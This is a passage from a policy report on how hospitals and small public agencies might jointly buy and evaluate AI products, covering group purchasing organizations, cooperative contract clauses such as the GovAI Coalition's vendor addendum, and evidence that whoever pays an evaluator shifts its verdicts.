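Suppose a small hospital needs 500 units of a product, a large one needs 5,000, and the rival source sells it for $10 a unit. The large hospital will pay the GPO up to about $10.27 per unit, because at that price the extra 27 cents per unit cancels out the $1,367 it saves on paperwork. The small hospital saves the same amount on paperwork, so it would pay up to $12.73. If the GPO wants both as customers, it charges $10.27. The large hospital then gains nothing, while the small one pays $137 more for the goods but saves $1,367 on paperwork, for a net gain of $1,230.

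In this model, raising the vendor's fee from 1 percent to 3 percent leaves both hospitals' total costs unchanged, because the GPO's price depends on what the hospitals could get elsewhere. The fee only moves profit from the manufacturer to the GPO. Hu and colleagues proved this for two special cases, and their computer calculations suggested it holds more widely.

The result depends heavily on hospitals having a rival source. A hospital whose health-record vendor sells the only sepsis model that works inside the vendor's software has no $10 alternative to hold the price down. The economic model also leaves out quality, since it assumes each hospital needs a fixed number of units of one product.

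Studies of real hospitals disagree about whether a bigger GPO is better. *Paradox of GPO size and a hospital's relative power for purchasing efficiency* (Kim, Sharma and Walker, 2024) analyzed 2,590 hospitals that belonged to the seven largest GPOs between 2009 and 2017. It compared each hospital's yearly supply costs with the hospital's and GPO's circumstances a year earlier. The GPO's size had no effect on supply costs. Hospitals with more power relative to their GPO had lower costs, but only if they did not belong to a larger hospital system. An independent hospital with enough power relative to its GPO may therefore have lower costs, but a 25-bed hospital probably has very little power relative to a national GPO.

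By contrast, *Hospital use of group purchasing organizations* (2025) linked a larger GPO membership to lower operating expenses, partly through lower inventory costs. *An Analysis of the Effects of Intra- and Interorganizational Arrangements on Hospital Supply Chain Efficiency* found no link between efficiency and buying heavily through large national GPOs. The three studies measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement.

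The largest savings figures come from the industry. The GPOs' trade association estimated that GPOs save hospitals an average of 13.1 percent on supplies and save the health system $34.1 billion a year (Becker's Hospital Review, *GPOs will save the healthcare industry $456B in the next decade*). A Wharton School survey, sponsored by the American Hospital Association and AHRMM, a group for hospital supply managers, also found that GPOs get hospitals lower prices (AHRMM, *Report Demonstrates Hospitals Value Group Purchasing Organizations*).

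A marketing professor quoted in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Researchers explore purchasing organizations to reduce health care costs* (2025) put the savings from one GPO, Vizient, at more than $30 billion a year. That is nearly as much as the trade association's total for all GPOs. The figures may refer to different years, but it would be unwise to base a budget on either.

According to *Hospital purchasing alliances* (2016), better numbers are hard to get because nobody collects data on regional and local purchasing groups. On the available evidence, small hospitals probably gain more than large ones from the reduced paperwork, but there is no good evidence that they also get better prices.

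### Whether GPOs used their power to improve products

GPOs can also influence how well suppliers perform. Kumar, Saini and three colleagues studied this in 2023 by surveying hospital purchasing managers and conducting about 25 interviews. *A Triadic Dance* (Mortazavi, 2023) reports that suppliers served hospitals better when the GPO monitored them. The benefit was greater when the hospital also monitored the supplier, and when the supplier depended on the GPO. A survey like this can't prove that the monitoring caused the better service, but it gives some support to splitting the monitoring of AI between a central team and members' staff.

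Some GPOs consider safety when they award contracts. One told GAO that it looks at concerns from FDA inspections, the source of raw materials and whether staff can scan the bar codes. Another stopped giving exclusive contracts to a drug maker that had failed to meet FDA standards. GPOs may also spend part of their fees on clinical evaluations of products and reviews of new technology.

Small manufacturers have long complained that GPO contracts keep better products out of hospitals. In the best-known case, Retractable Technologies, which makes a syringe whose needle withdraws after use so that it can't prick a nurse, sued Becton Dickinson, the largest syringe maker, along with the manufacturer Tyco and two large GPOs, Premier and Novation. It alleged that their contracts and discounts had shut its syringe out of hospitals. Tyco and the GPOs settled in 2003, and Becton Dickinson paid $100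 million to settle in 2004, so no jury decided whether the contracts were illegal.

Loyalty discounts can have this effect even if nobody intends it. Suppose a hospital buys $500,000 of supplies from one vendor and gets 5 percent off if it buys at least 90 percent of them there. It wants to buy its syringes, which make up $100,000 of that total, from a small company with a safer design. Switching would lose the hospital the whole $25,000 discount, so the small company could charge no more than $75,000 without leaving the hospital worse off. An AI company that competes with a tool bundled into a hospital's record system faces a similar disadvantage.

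The largest GPOs told GAO that their contracts let them add innovative products at any time. *Controversial Role of GPOs in Healthcare-Product Supply Chains* (Hu and Schwarz, 2011) uses another theoretical model, in which GPOs make manufacturers compete harder and lower prices but also reduce manufacturers' incentive to improve existing products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received complaints about GPO contracts every year but took no enforcement action in the decade before GAO's report. Its staff said a lack of data made the complaints hard to investigate.

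Low prices may also contribute to shortages. If a GPO bargains the price of a generic drug down until only one factory still makes it, a fault at that factory can leave hospitals without the drug. In February 2024 the FTC and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the public whether GPOs and drug wholesalers were contributing to shortages, and they accepted comments until 30 May 2024 (FTC, 2024). The request sought evidence and did not determine who was at fault. The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, had urged the FTC to investigate two years earlier (*FTC and HHS Crack Down on Consolidated GPOs' Role in Drug Shortages*, 2024).

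GPOs present themselves as part of the solution. Vizient runs a program that requires drug makers to keep extra stock of certain essential medicines, according to the *20th Annual Report to the Public* (2026) of the Healthcare Group Purchasing Industry Initiative, the industry's own ethics body. The program is a useful precedent because it shows that a large GPO can write a demand other than a low price into its contracts. This demand is also easy to check, because someone can count the stock.

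There is less evidence that GPOs test the products they contract for. In October 2025 Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, the leaders of the Senate's committee on aging, began asking large GPOs, including Premier (Scott and Gillibrand, 2025), about weaknesses in the drug supply. In May 2026 the senators thanked Vizient, Premier and HealthTrust for detailed information and praised their contracting processes. After more than six months of correspondence, though, they evidently still didn't know whether the companies tested products themselves, because they asked each one whether it did "any quality testing independently" and gave it until 15 June to answer (Senate Special Committee on Aging, 2026).

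They put much of the blame on poor information. They asked whether the FDA or the manufacturer tells a GPO when inspectors find violations, and whether anyone has to do so by a deadline. *Chairman Rick Scott, Ranking Member Kirsten Gillibrand Press Nation's Largest Pharmaceutical Distributors*, from the Senate Special Committee on Aging, describes a blood pressure drug that was found in 2021 to contain a probable carcinogen. The contamination came from a Chinese ingredient maker that the FDA had exempted from an import alert. The committee also reports that large distributors, which are separate companies from the GPOs, admitted buying drugs from factories with such exemptions.

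Premier has told senators that GPOs play a vital role in vetting manufacturers for quality. That may well be true, but vetting can mean just reading inspection reports, and a GPO that doesn't also have pills tested in a laboratory will miss whatever the inspectors missed.

### How the industry checks itself

After Senate hearings on GPOs in 2002, the industry adopted codes of conduct, and in 2005 nine GPOs founded the Healthcare Group Purchasing Industry Initiative. Two former members of Congress lead it, and a law firm runs it. Every year, each GPO answers more than 50 questions about its practices and is then interviewed. The initiative publishes the answers, so a hospital can read what its GPO has declared about fees and conflicts of interest.

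All of the member GPOs met their obligations in the latest report, so a hospital can't learn much from that check when choosing between two of them. Members can comment on a draft of the report but can't change it, and only a committee of their own executives can suspend a member. According to the report, GPOs produce substantial savings nationally, though the survey "does not measure specifics." The report also finds little evidence that vendor fees harm the market.

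The initiative also lets vendors file grievances against GPOs. No vendor had filed one by 2014, and the initiative's representatives told GAO that too few vendors probably knew about the process.

Some of the industry's rules would still suit a pooled evaluation body. They bar employees who can influence purchases from owning shares in the vendors concerned, and the disclosure rules extend to those employees' immediate families. These rules help less when the GPO itself has other business interests. In February 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy asked Apexus, a Vizient subsidiary that works on a federal drug discount program, about potential conflicts of interest with its parent company. His letter (Cassidy, 2026) doesn't establish that either company did anything wrong.

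### What GPOs do about AI

Large GPOs already sign contracts for AI products. Andor Health (2026) announced that Premier had awarded it three national agreements for its software, which uses AI agents for virtual care, communication between clinicians, and remote patient monitoring. Premier's members can now buy the software on terms it negotiated, but they can't tell from the award alone whether anyone tested the software on patients like theirs.

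Vizient has a general review process for new technology. Selected suppliers demonstrate their products to staff from member hospitals, and member councils and task forces review the products. The review, which Vizient describes as rigorous, can lead to a contract. Experienced nurses at a demonstration might notice that an alarm would interrupt their work at the wrong moment, but they couldn't tell how many cases of sepsis the software would miss on their ward.

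The Healthcare Group Purchasing Industry Initiative expects GPOs to be "well-positioned to assess AI products," using the methods they already apply to new medical technology. Most of the AI work it describes is for the GPOs' own operations. HPS, for example, tests how language models handle its own data, and Yankee Alliance uses AI to analyze contracts and has a committee to manage the risks. Some GPOs also sell AI platforms to their members. If one of them started grading AI products, it could end up grading products that compete with the ones it sells.

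The public record shows contracts and expert reviews, but no program in which a GPO tests vendors' AI on members' data and shares the results. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The five largest GPOs kept about $700 million in vendor fees in 2012 after passing on $1.6 billion, and the $200,000 assumed earlier for the shared part of a test is about 0.03 percent of what they kept.

AI contracts alone might not pay for the tests. If a GPO keeps $900 of every $100,000 in sales, members would have to spend about $22 million on a product to cover a $200,000 test. At $50,000 per hospital, about 444 hospitals would have to buy it. With fewer buyers, the GPO would have to use income from other products, such as bandages and drugs, or charge its members.

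### What carries over from syringes to software

Of the benefits GPOs offer, the savings on paperwork carry over best to AI purchasing. At $1,367 per contract, a hospital with nine AI products would save about $12,300. GPOs are good at reducing this contracting cost, but local testing would cost the same hospital far more, $90,000 at the $10,000 per product assumed earlier.

Their contracting methods could also help. Vizient's demand for extra stock suggests that a buying group could demand advance notice of updates, or the right to stay on an old version. Keeping two vendors on contract would make it easier for a hospital to leave a bad product, but only if both products work with its record system, and many won't.

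GPOs' way of judging products transfers poorly to AI. A syringe works much the same in every hospital, so a committee of nurses from six hospitals can choose one for hundreds of others. The sepsis model, however, needed very different alarm thresholds in different health systems. Kumar and colleagues suspect, though they didn't test it, that buying groups matter less for customized products because members want different things. If so, an AI tool that each hospital has to tune is harder for a GPO to judge than a standard product such as a bandage.

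A syringe also stays the same after the hospital buys it. If an AI product changes twice a year, hospitals will be using its seventh version by the end of a three-year contract. A GPO that reviews products only when it awards contracts would have reviewed only the first. GPOs can also rely on the FDA to inspect drug factories, though the results can arrive late, but the FDA doesn't check much of the AI that hospitals use.

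The usual fee would also reward a GPO for keeping quiet about problems. Suppose 200 hospitals each pay $50,000 a year for an AI subscription, and the vendor pays the GPO 3 percent of that, or $300,000 a year. If the GPO warns the hospitals about a dangerous fault and half of them cancel, it loses $150,000 a year, including the part it would have passed on to member hospitals. A GPO has less to lose by warning about a faulty infusion pump, because it has usually collected its fee long before anyone finds the fault.

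## Public cooperative contracts and how one agency's terms reach another

Towns and school districts can buy as a group through cooperative contracts, in which one public agency runs a competition and signs a contract that other agencies can also use. A town that joins gets the same vendor, price and legal terms, so a good testing clause could reach hundreds of towns that would never have written one. If the first agency leaves the clause out, the others will probably go without it too.

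### From the lead agency to the town

American programs work in several ways. NASPO ValuePoint belongs to the national association of state purchasing officials, and one state leads each contract. Sourcewell, a public agency in Minnesota, awards contracts itself. OMNIA Partners is a private company that promotes contracts awarded by public agencies. A purchase through NASPO ValuePoint typically has five steps:

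1. A lead state writes the requirements, invites bids and scores them.
2. The lead state signs a master agreement with each winning vendor.
3. Another state joins by signing an addendum with the vendor, and can add terms of its own.
4. Agencies in that state, usually including its towns, order from the vendor under the addendum.
5. The vendor reports its sales and pays the program a fee.

A town can usually order directly under a contract from Sourcewell or the Texas Department of Information Resources, without the third step. Using a contract that another agency signed is often called piggybacking.

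NASPO ValuePoint's standard fee is 0.25 percent of sales, below the 3 percent common among hospital GPOs. Sourcewell and the Texas department set the rate in each contract. At 0.25 percent, a town that spends $6,000 a year on a chatbot generates $15 in fees. A 2 percent fee would bring in $120, still too little to pay someone to check the chatbot. But 400 such towns would bring in $48,000 a year at 2 percent, enough for some shared testing if the program chose to spend the money that way.

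Most state AI contracts seem to come through cooperative purchasing. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) examined 621 contracts compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. More than four in five had been negotiated through NASPO ValuePoint, so a few lead states write terms for much of the country.

Those terms have little to do with AI. Kim and Kesari also classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, the states that started many of the NASPO agreements. They counted 77 percent as boilerplate. Transparency provisions, such as audit rights, made up 5.3 percent, cybersecurity 3 percent, and fairness and accountability, including bias testing, 2.4 percent. Only about 90 provisions fell in the fairness and accountability category, so at least 120 of the 215 contracts had none of them.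 These percentages are a crude measure, because one precise audit clause can be more useful than ten vague ones. The boilerplate also includes indemnification, which could matter a great deal to a town whose chatbot harms someone.

It is harder to say whether cooperative contracts save money. Kim and Kesari write that these contracts can lower administrative costs and increase bargaining power, but give no measured savings. They also cite the advocacy group's finding that many AI systems enter government through cooperative agreements or emergency exemptions that bypass competitive bidding. This is only partly right for cooperative contracts, because the lead agency holds a competition. But that agency chooses a product for its own needs, and the town that joins may never compare that product with another.

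Contracts in the same collection last seven years on average. In late 2026, a town might still use a seven-year contract signed in 2020 to buy a chatbot that didn't exist when the lead agency wrote the terms.

### How the GovAI Coalition grew

The GovAI Coalition is the main American attempt to put better terms into these contracts. In 2023, vendors were reluctant to answer questions from San José staff about privacy and data use. Staff at other agencies had the same trouble, according to the coalition, so San José called a first meeting that November. The coalition published its templates in March 2024.

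Its published membership figures count both people and agencies, and the two are easy to confuse.

| Date | People | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | not given | about 50 |
| March 2024 | over 400 | over 150 |
| Early 2025 | over 1,700 | 600 |
| August 2025 | over 2,500 | over 850 |
| April 2026 | over 3,000 | 900 |

The early 2025 figures come from Pavilion, a company that runs a search platform for public contracts, and the latest figures come from StateScoop. The GovAI Coalition's *Join the Coalition* page has a shorter public list of "over 600" agencies, with a few duplicates. The list includes a cemetery district and a mosquito control district, so some very small bodies have joined.

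Joining the GovAI Coalition commits an agency to very little, so membership numbers don't show how many agencies use its templates. *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (GovAI Coalition, 2024) set a target of 200 completed FactSheets, the coalition's questionnaire for vendors, by March 2025. That August, the GovAI Coalition (2025) reported just over 50.

San José's council voted unanimously in April 2026 to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation was to pay for the change. According to a memo described by San José Spotlight, other funders were reluctant to give while the coalition remained government-backed. Macasero reported that board members serve as individuals under the plan. Their votes would therefore not commit their cities to buy or refuse anything, which limits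 the coalition's leverage.

Companies can join most of the coalition's activities, but not those that may involve procurement. The coalition says this is to protect the companies, since a vendor that helped shape a purchase might be disqualified from bidding. The rule also keeps vendors off the procurement committee, where they might weaken the terms they will later have to sign.

### What the vendor agreement requires

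The coalition's Vendor Agreement is an addendum that an agency attaches to a contract or a request for bids. It has ten provisions on matters such as performance, bias, human oversight and auditing. The coalition expects each agency's lawyers to adapt it, so the wording varies.

An addendum in the District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook* appears to be one such adaptation. The handbook cites San José's FactSheet and policy manual, and the District is on the coalition's membership list. The table summarizes the addendum's provisions on testing, performance and incidents.

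| Subject | What the vendor must do | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FactSheet | Confirm that it is accurate, and update it yearly and within 30 days of a substantive change | Which changes are substantive |
| Performance | Give the District the means to monitor accuracy, and report the accuracy | The minimum score and how often to report |
| Bias | Provide evidence that it manages bias effectively for the setting | Who runs the tests |
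| Monitoring | Check performance regularly, fix violations and report them promptly | How anyone else would learn of a violation |
| Audits | Give access to documents and staff at no extra cost | Who will carry out the audit |
| Incidents | Investigate and report when the District asks | How the District finds out that something happened |
| Repairs | Resolve the problem within 10 days of notice, then show that the system is fixed or declare it unsuitable | What evidence is good enough |

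The District can also order the vendor to stop using the system immediately. Breaking any term of the addendum is a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the contract, and the addendum overrides any conflicting license terms. These terms give a buyer strong powers once it knows something is wrong.

The terms are less useful for finding out how well a product works. A chatbot vendor that reports 60 percent accuracy has met its duty to report, though the vendor also promises that the product is suitable for its intended use, and the District could still argue that it isn't. A vendor can easily confirm its FactSheet if the answers are as vague as those Kuehnert and colleagues found. The addendum also gives the District no express right to share test results with other agencies. Public records law might require the District to release them anyway, but a pooled evaluation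 body should ask for that right in writing.

Nine clauses in the City of Everett's signed *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026), a $460,000 software contract in Washington State, closely match the District's. Everett also belongs to the coalition, so the coalition's template is the likely source, though the clauses don't mention it.

Everett's version has two useful additions. City of Everett records show that its definition of an AI incident expressly includes giving false information, so an invented parking rule could count. The vendor must also give the means of monitoring to the city "or an entity working on behalf of City," which could be a pooled evaluation body.

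The number of other signed contracts that contain the coalition's clauses is unknown. Its published figures cover members, FactSheets and shared contracts, but not contracts signed on its terms. No lawsuit or contract cancellation based on one of the clauses seems to have become public. This may be because vendors are complying, agencies are settling problems quietly, or nobody is checking.

### What the Contract Hub passes on

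In early 2025 the coalition and Pavilion launched the AI Contract Hub, a free collection of AI contracts that agencies can copy or buy from. Pavilion lists lower costs, faster purchases and stronger collective bargaining among the hub's benefits, but it is describing its own platform.

The coalition's August 2025 slides state that members had submitted more than 100 cooperative contracts, and elsewhere that the hub held more than 50. The difference might come from duplicates, expired contracts or a review before listing.

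A contract can be in the hub without containing the coalition's terms. In early 2025, the examples on Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* page included an AI services contract from the Texas department and two Sourcewell contracts for vehicle tracking. Judging by their numbers, the Sourcewell contracts appear to date from February 2021, almost three years before the coalition existed. A town that finds a contract through the hub still has to check it for testing clauses and add them if they are missing.

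### A small town buys a chatbot

Suppose the town of 800 residents buys a chatbot for $6,000 a year through a larger city's contract. That contract has an addendum like the District's and joining terms like those in the City of Santa Ana's *Knowledge Assistant Licensing Agreement* (2026), a real contract with the company Madison AI. Six months later, the chatbot tells a resident that a new garage doesn't need a permit, and the resident builds the garage.

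Under Santa Ana's joining terms, other agencies can get the same conditions and prices, but each agency has to sign its own agreement with the vendor. The town should make sure that its agreement includes the AI addendum and that the addendum names the town.

If an agency copies another's contract terms unchanged, they may name the wrong government body. The City of Santa Ana's *Generative AI Disclosure Obligations*, an exhibit in its contract records, requires the contractor to notify "the State" if it intends to supply generative AI. If a town copied that sentence into its own contract, the vendor could meet its duty without notifying the town.

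The town and the city can each use their own contract to demand accuracy figures from the vendor for their own chatbot, but not for the other's. The town can ask the city for a copy of the city's figures or file a public records request, though the vendor might object that the figures are trade secrets.

The town can sue the vendor under its own agreement. The city can't sue for the town, and Santa Ana's terms make each agency responsible for its own disputes and free the original agency from any liability for the others. The GovAI Coalition has no claim because it never signed anything. The resident usually can't enforce the contract either, but might try to sue the town. The addendum would then require the vendor to defend the town and cover its losses, which the vendor can do only if it has enough money or insurance.

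A lawsuit makes little sense for the town. Forty hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour would cost $12,000, twice the chatbot's yearly price. The town would do better to order the vendor to switch off the chatbot, give the vendor ten days to repair it, and cancel the contract if the repair fails.

The resident will probably be the one who notices the breach, when an inspector arrives. The vendor has promised to monitor the system but may not know the town's zoning rules. A clerk who asks 50 test questions has about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one error if 2 percent of the system's answers are wrong, and over 99 percent if 10 percent are wrong.

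The GovAI Coalition's template for handling incidents lists declining accuracy as a reason to report an incident, but the agency's own team leader, who in this town may be the part-time mayor, has to decide whether the decline is serious enough to act on.

Larger places miss problems too. Forrester's *Rules Of The Road* describes a Business Insider investigation of license plate readers that Flock Safety sold to Roseville, California. Over two years, 71 percent of the alerts sent to Roseville police involved a misread plate. That figure applies only to alerts, and most plates never trigger one. Roseville's policy already required officers to verify alerts before acting, but it evidently didn't stop the problem from continuing.

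A pooled body could use one of Santa Ana's reporting terms. Within two months of each new agreement, the vendor must tell the original agency who bought the product, what the vendor supplied and at what price. The city would therefore have a list of everyone to warn about the garage error. The clause doesn't require the city to warn them, but the city could easily do so by email.

### The European model clauses

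European public buyers have a similar template, the EU model contractual clauses for AI. A community of practice on public procurement updated them on 5 March 2025, and they remain voluntary, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, and the light version is for others.

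IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* explains that only the full version requires a quality management system, a conformity assessment before delivery (a check that the system meets the legal requirements) and detailed audit terms. The full version also requires the vendor to disclose detailed performance metrics. A chatbot that answers questions about garages would probably not be high-risk, so a small European town would normally start from the light version. It could ask for the stronger terms anyway, but it would have to know they exist and persuade the vendor to accept them.

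The District's addendum includes its own penalties, while the European clauses rely on another document for many of theirs. The 2023 version has no conditions on liability, payment, acceptance or applicable law because buyers are meant to attach it to a contract that already covers them (Public Buyers Community, 2023). If that contract is weak, a town could have a detailed list of the vendor's duties but no quick remedy when the vendor ignores them.

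In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells called the 2025 changes minor. He also criticized the accompanying commentary for offering little help with using the clauses, which is the help a small town needs most.

### Whether a clause helps if nobody enforces it

Copying a clause into a hundred towns' contracts takes little effort, but enforcing it takes somebody's time in each town. Suppose a vendor earns $2,000 a year in margin from each town, and proper testing and reporting would cost it $20,000 a year in total. If each town has a 1 percent chance of noticing a breach and canceling, the vendor expects to lose $2,000 by ignoring the clause, so a vendor that cares only about profit will ignore it. If one shared tester checked the product and told every town, and 20 percent canceled, the vendor would lose $40,000, which is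 more than the testing and reporting would cost.

A clause can still help even if no one tests the product. Some vendors will keep a promise because they made it, or because their lawyers insist. A clerk who asks for accuracy figures can point to the signed contract, which makes the request harder to ignore. And if something goes wrong, the town can stop using the product and end the contract without arguing over whether it has the right to.

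But an unenforced clause can put honest vendors at a disadvantage. A vendor that spends $20,000 on testing has to recover the money, while a careless competitor can sign the same clause, do no testing and offer a lower price. Town officials may also skip their own 50 questions because they assume the contract already ensures testing.

Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen without such terms. Between 2013 and 2015, its automated system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. Kim and Kesari point out that neither the original contract nor the one for the system's replacement had meaningful provisions for independent performance audits, and argue that such clauses could have exposed the errors. Michigan would still have had to use the clauses and act on the audit results.

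Stricter clauses might help, but vendors may resist them. When the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency, drafted an AI clause for federal contracts, contractors objected that its language was too broad and could discourage them from using AI. The agency decided to take more time and seek further comments, according to CGP (2026), an association representing those contractors. A town has much less to offer a reluctant vendor than the federal government does. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* guide warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

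Kim and Kesari propose shorter contracts under the principle "no test, no renewal." A small town can enforce this rule more easily than a duty to report, because the vendor has to produce test results to keep the customer, and the town doesn't have to discover a breach or hire a lawyer. But the town must be willing to let the contract lapse, and somebody has to judge whether the test was any good.

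Towns could share that work. If a hundred of them used Everett's wording and named the same body to monitor the product, the vendor would have to give that body the means to check all hundred chatbots. If each town paid $200 a year, together they would have $20,000 a year for the monitoring.

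## Who pays the evaluator and how payment changes the verdict

A hundred towns that each pay $200 a year can hire an evaluator to check their chatbots. The vendor could easily pay the $20,000 instead, but the evaluator might then lose the job for reporting that the chatbot is bad.

A conflict of interest is a payment or tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favor one verdict. It exists even if the evaluator reports honestly. Suppose a laboratory that works for a vendor reports that a sepsis model catches 80 percent of cases, when it catches 60. The report is fraud if the laboratory knew the true figure, and an error if someone mislabeled a spreadsheet column. A similar error could have hurt the vendor instead. Capture is a lasting shift in a body's decisions toward the interests of those it should be checking, so a single bad report can't establish it.

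An evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if the vendor doesn't pay for the test. It may own shares in the vendor, sell a rival product or need the vendor's permission to test. Its staff may hope to work for the vendor.

The prospect of repeat business can matter more than the fee for one test. Suppose a laboratory charges $20,000 per test and expects five more orders from the same vendor. If a failing verdict raises the chance of losing those orders from 10 to 60 percent, it costs the laboratory $50,000 in expected income, two and a half times the fee.

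### Where the money can come from

A pooled body has five main sources of money, and each gives it a reason to lean in some direction.

| Who pays | Verdict the money favors | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors, through fees | A pass, especially for vendors that order many tests | Vendors that expect to fail won't order one |
| Members, through dues | A pass for products that most members already use | Members may quit and read the reports for free |
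| Governments | Approval of products that the government promotes or has bought | A new budget can end the work |
| Foundations and other donors | Findings that fit the donor's cause, whether for or against AI | Grants run out |
| Insurers | Strictness about harms that lead to claims | Little interest in harms that nobody claims for |

Vendors are the easiest source of funding for an evaluator. Hospital group purchasing organizations get most of their funding from vendor fees, and under the Coalition for Health AI's testing arrangement, the developer was to pay. A vendor that earns $10 million a year from a product can afford a $200,000 test much more easily than 40 small hospitals can. Refusing vendor money is expensive, and it makes sense only if vendor payment changes verdicts.

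### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how payment changes an evaluator's verdict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid its auditor, but the other rules looked strict. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, needed recertification every two years and could lose its certificate for false reports.

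In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write that plants and auditors told them a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping the measurements.

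The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover real measurements.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
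4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The half whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, compared with about 5 percent under the new system. The old system did especially badly on airborne particles. Its auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent did.

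Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had no reason to please the owner, so auditor quality can't explain the difference.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the other group, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1 percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from a regulator that had cut off water or electricity to nearly one in ten plants in the year before the experiment. An AI evaluator with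 no penalties behind it might get honest reports, but products might not improve.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes because the plants got them all together. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately and doubted that some would work alone. For example, an auditor with a fixed fee from a central pool might still be lenient with a plant that could choose it again next year. When the bonus for accuracy began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which suggests that the bonus had an effect. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

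A pooled body could copy the rechecks fairly cheaply. If it orders ten tests a year at $20,000 each, repeating two of them costs $40,000, or $1,000 for each of 40 members. If each report has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, a laboratory that falsified five would have about a 67 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked. Random assignment would be harder to copy, since only two or three laboratories may be able to test a given product. The central pool could be even harder to copy. The researchers raised the money in Gujarat, so the experiment can't show whether the plants would have agreed to fund audits they didn't control.

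### Bond ratings before and after a change of customer

A bond rating is an agency's judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Standard & Poor's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it. After it began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

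This pattern fits the idea that agencies please whoever pays them, but it comes from one agency's change, and the payment method was not randomly assigned. Some of the higher ratings may have been right, because a company that pays an agency may show it private figures that could justify a better rating. An AI vendor might likewise give more access to a laboratory it has hired than to one working for its customers. The pooled body can reduce this disadvantage by writing access for its chosen tester into members' contracts, as European banks do for audits.

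### What medical trials add

Drug companies fund many of the trials of their own products, so medical researchers have had many opportunities to study the effects of sponsorship. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked well (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favored a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions, though the reviewers rated the evidence for this as low quality.

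The sponsored studies did at least as well as the others on standard checks of method. They more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment. A hospital that checks only whether a vendor's test followed proper methods could therefore miss the bias.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. This accounts for the possibility that companies simply fund trials of better drugs. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a product looked 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

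Most of this difference arose because companies were more likely to publish a trial if their own drug did well. Adding the unpublished trials shrank the gap. The sponsorship effect was also smaller after leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, but other medical research practices changed during those years too, so registration may not be the only cause.

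A newer review by a team that included Lundh makes the effect of funding alone look less certain. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant link overall between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's estimated effect. But in the studies that assessed whether the funder could influence the trial, a high risk of such influence was associated with effects exaggerated by 12 percent on average (confidence interval 3 to 21 percent). The researchers had planned this comparison in advance but still asked for others to confirm it.

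Sharing the funding may help too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 percent of those funded by industry and others. But companies may look for partners when a trial is risky, so the partners may not have caused the difference.

A vendor's funding may therefore bias the verdict less if the vendor can't design the test, analyze the data or withhold the result. These studies are about drugs and devices, and nobody seems to have similarly compared AI tests with different funders.

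### FrontierMath and the benchmark's owner

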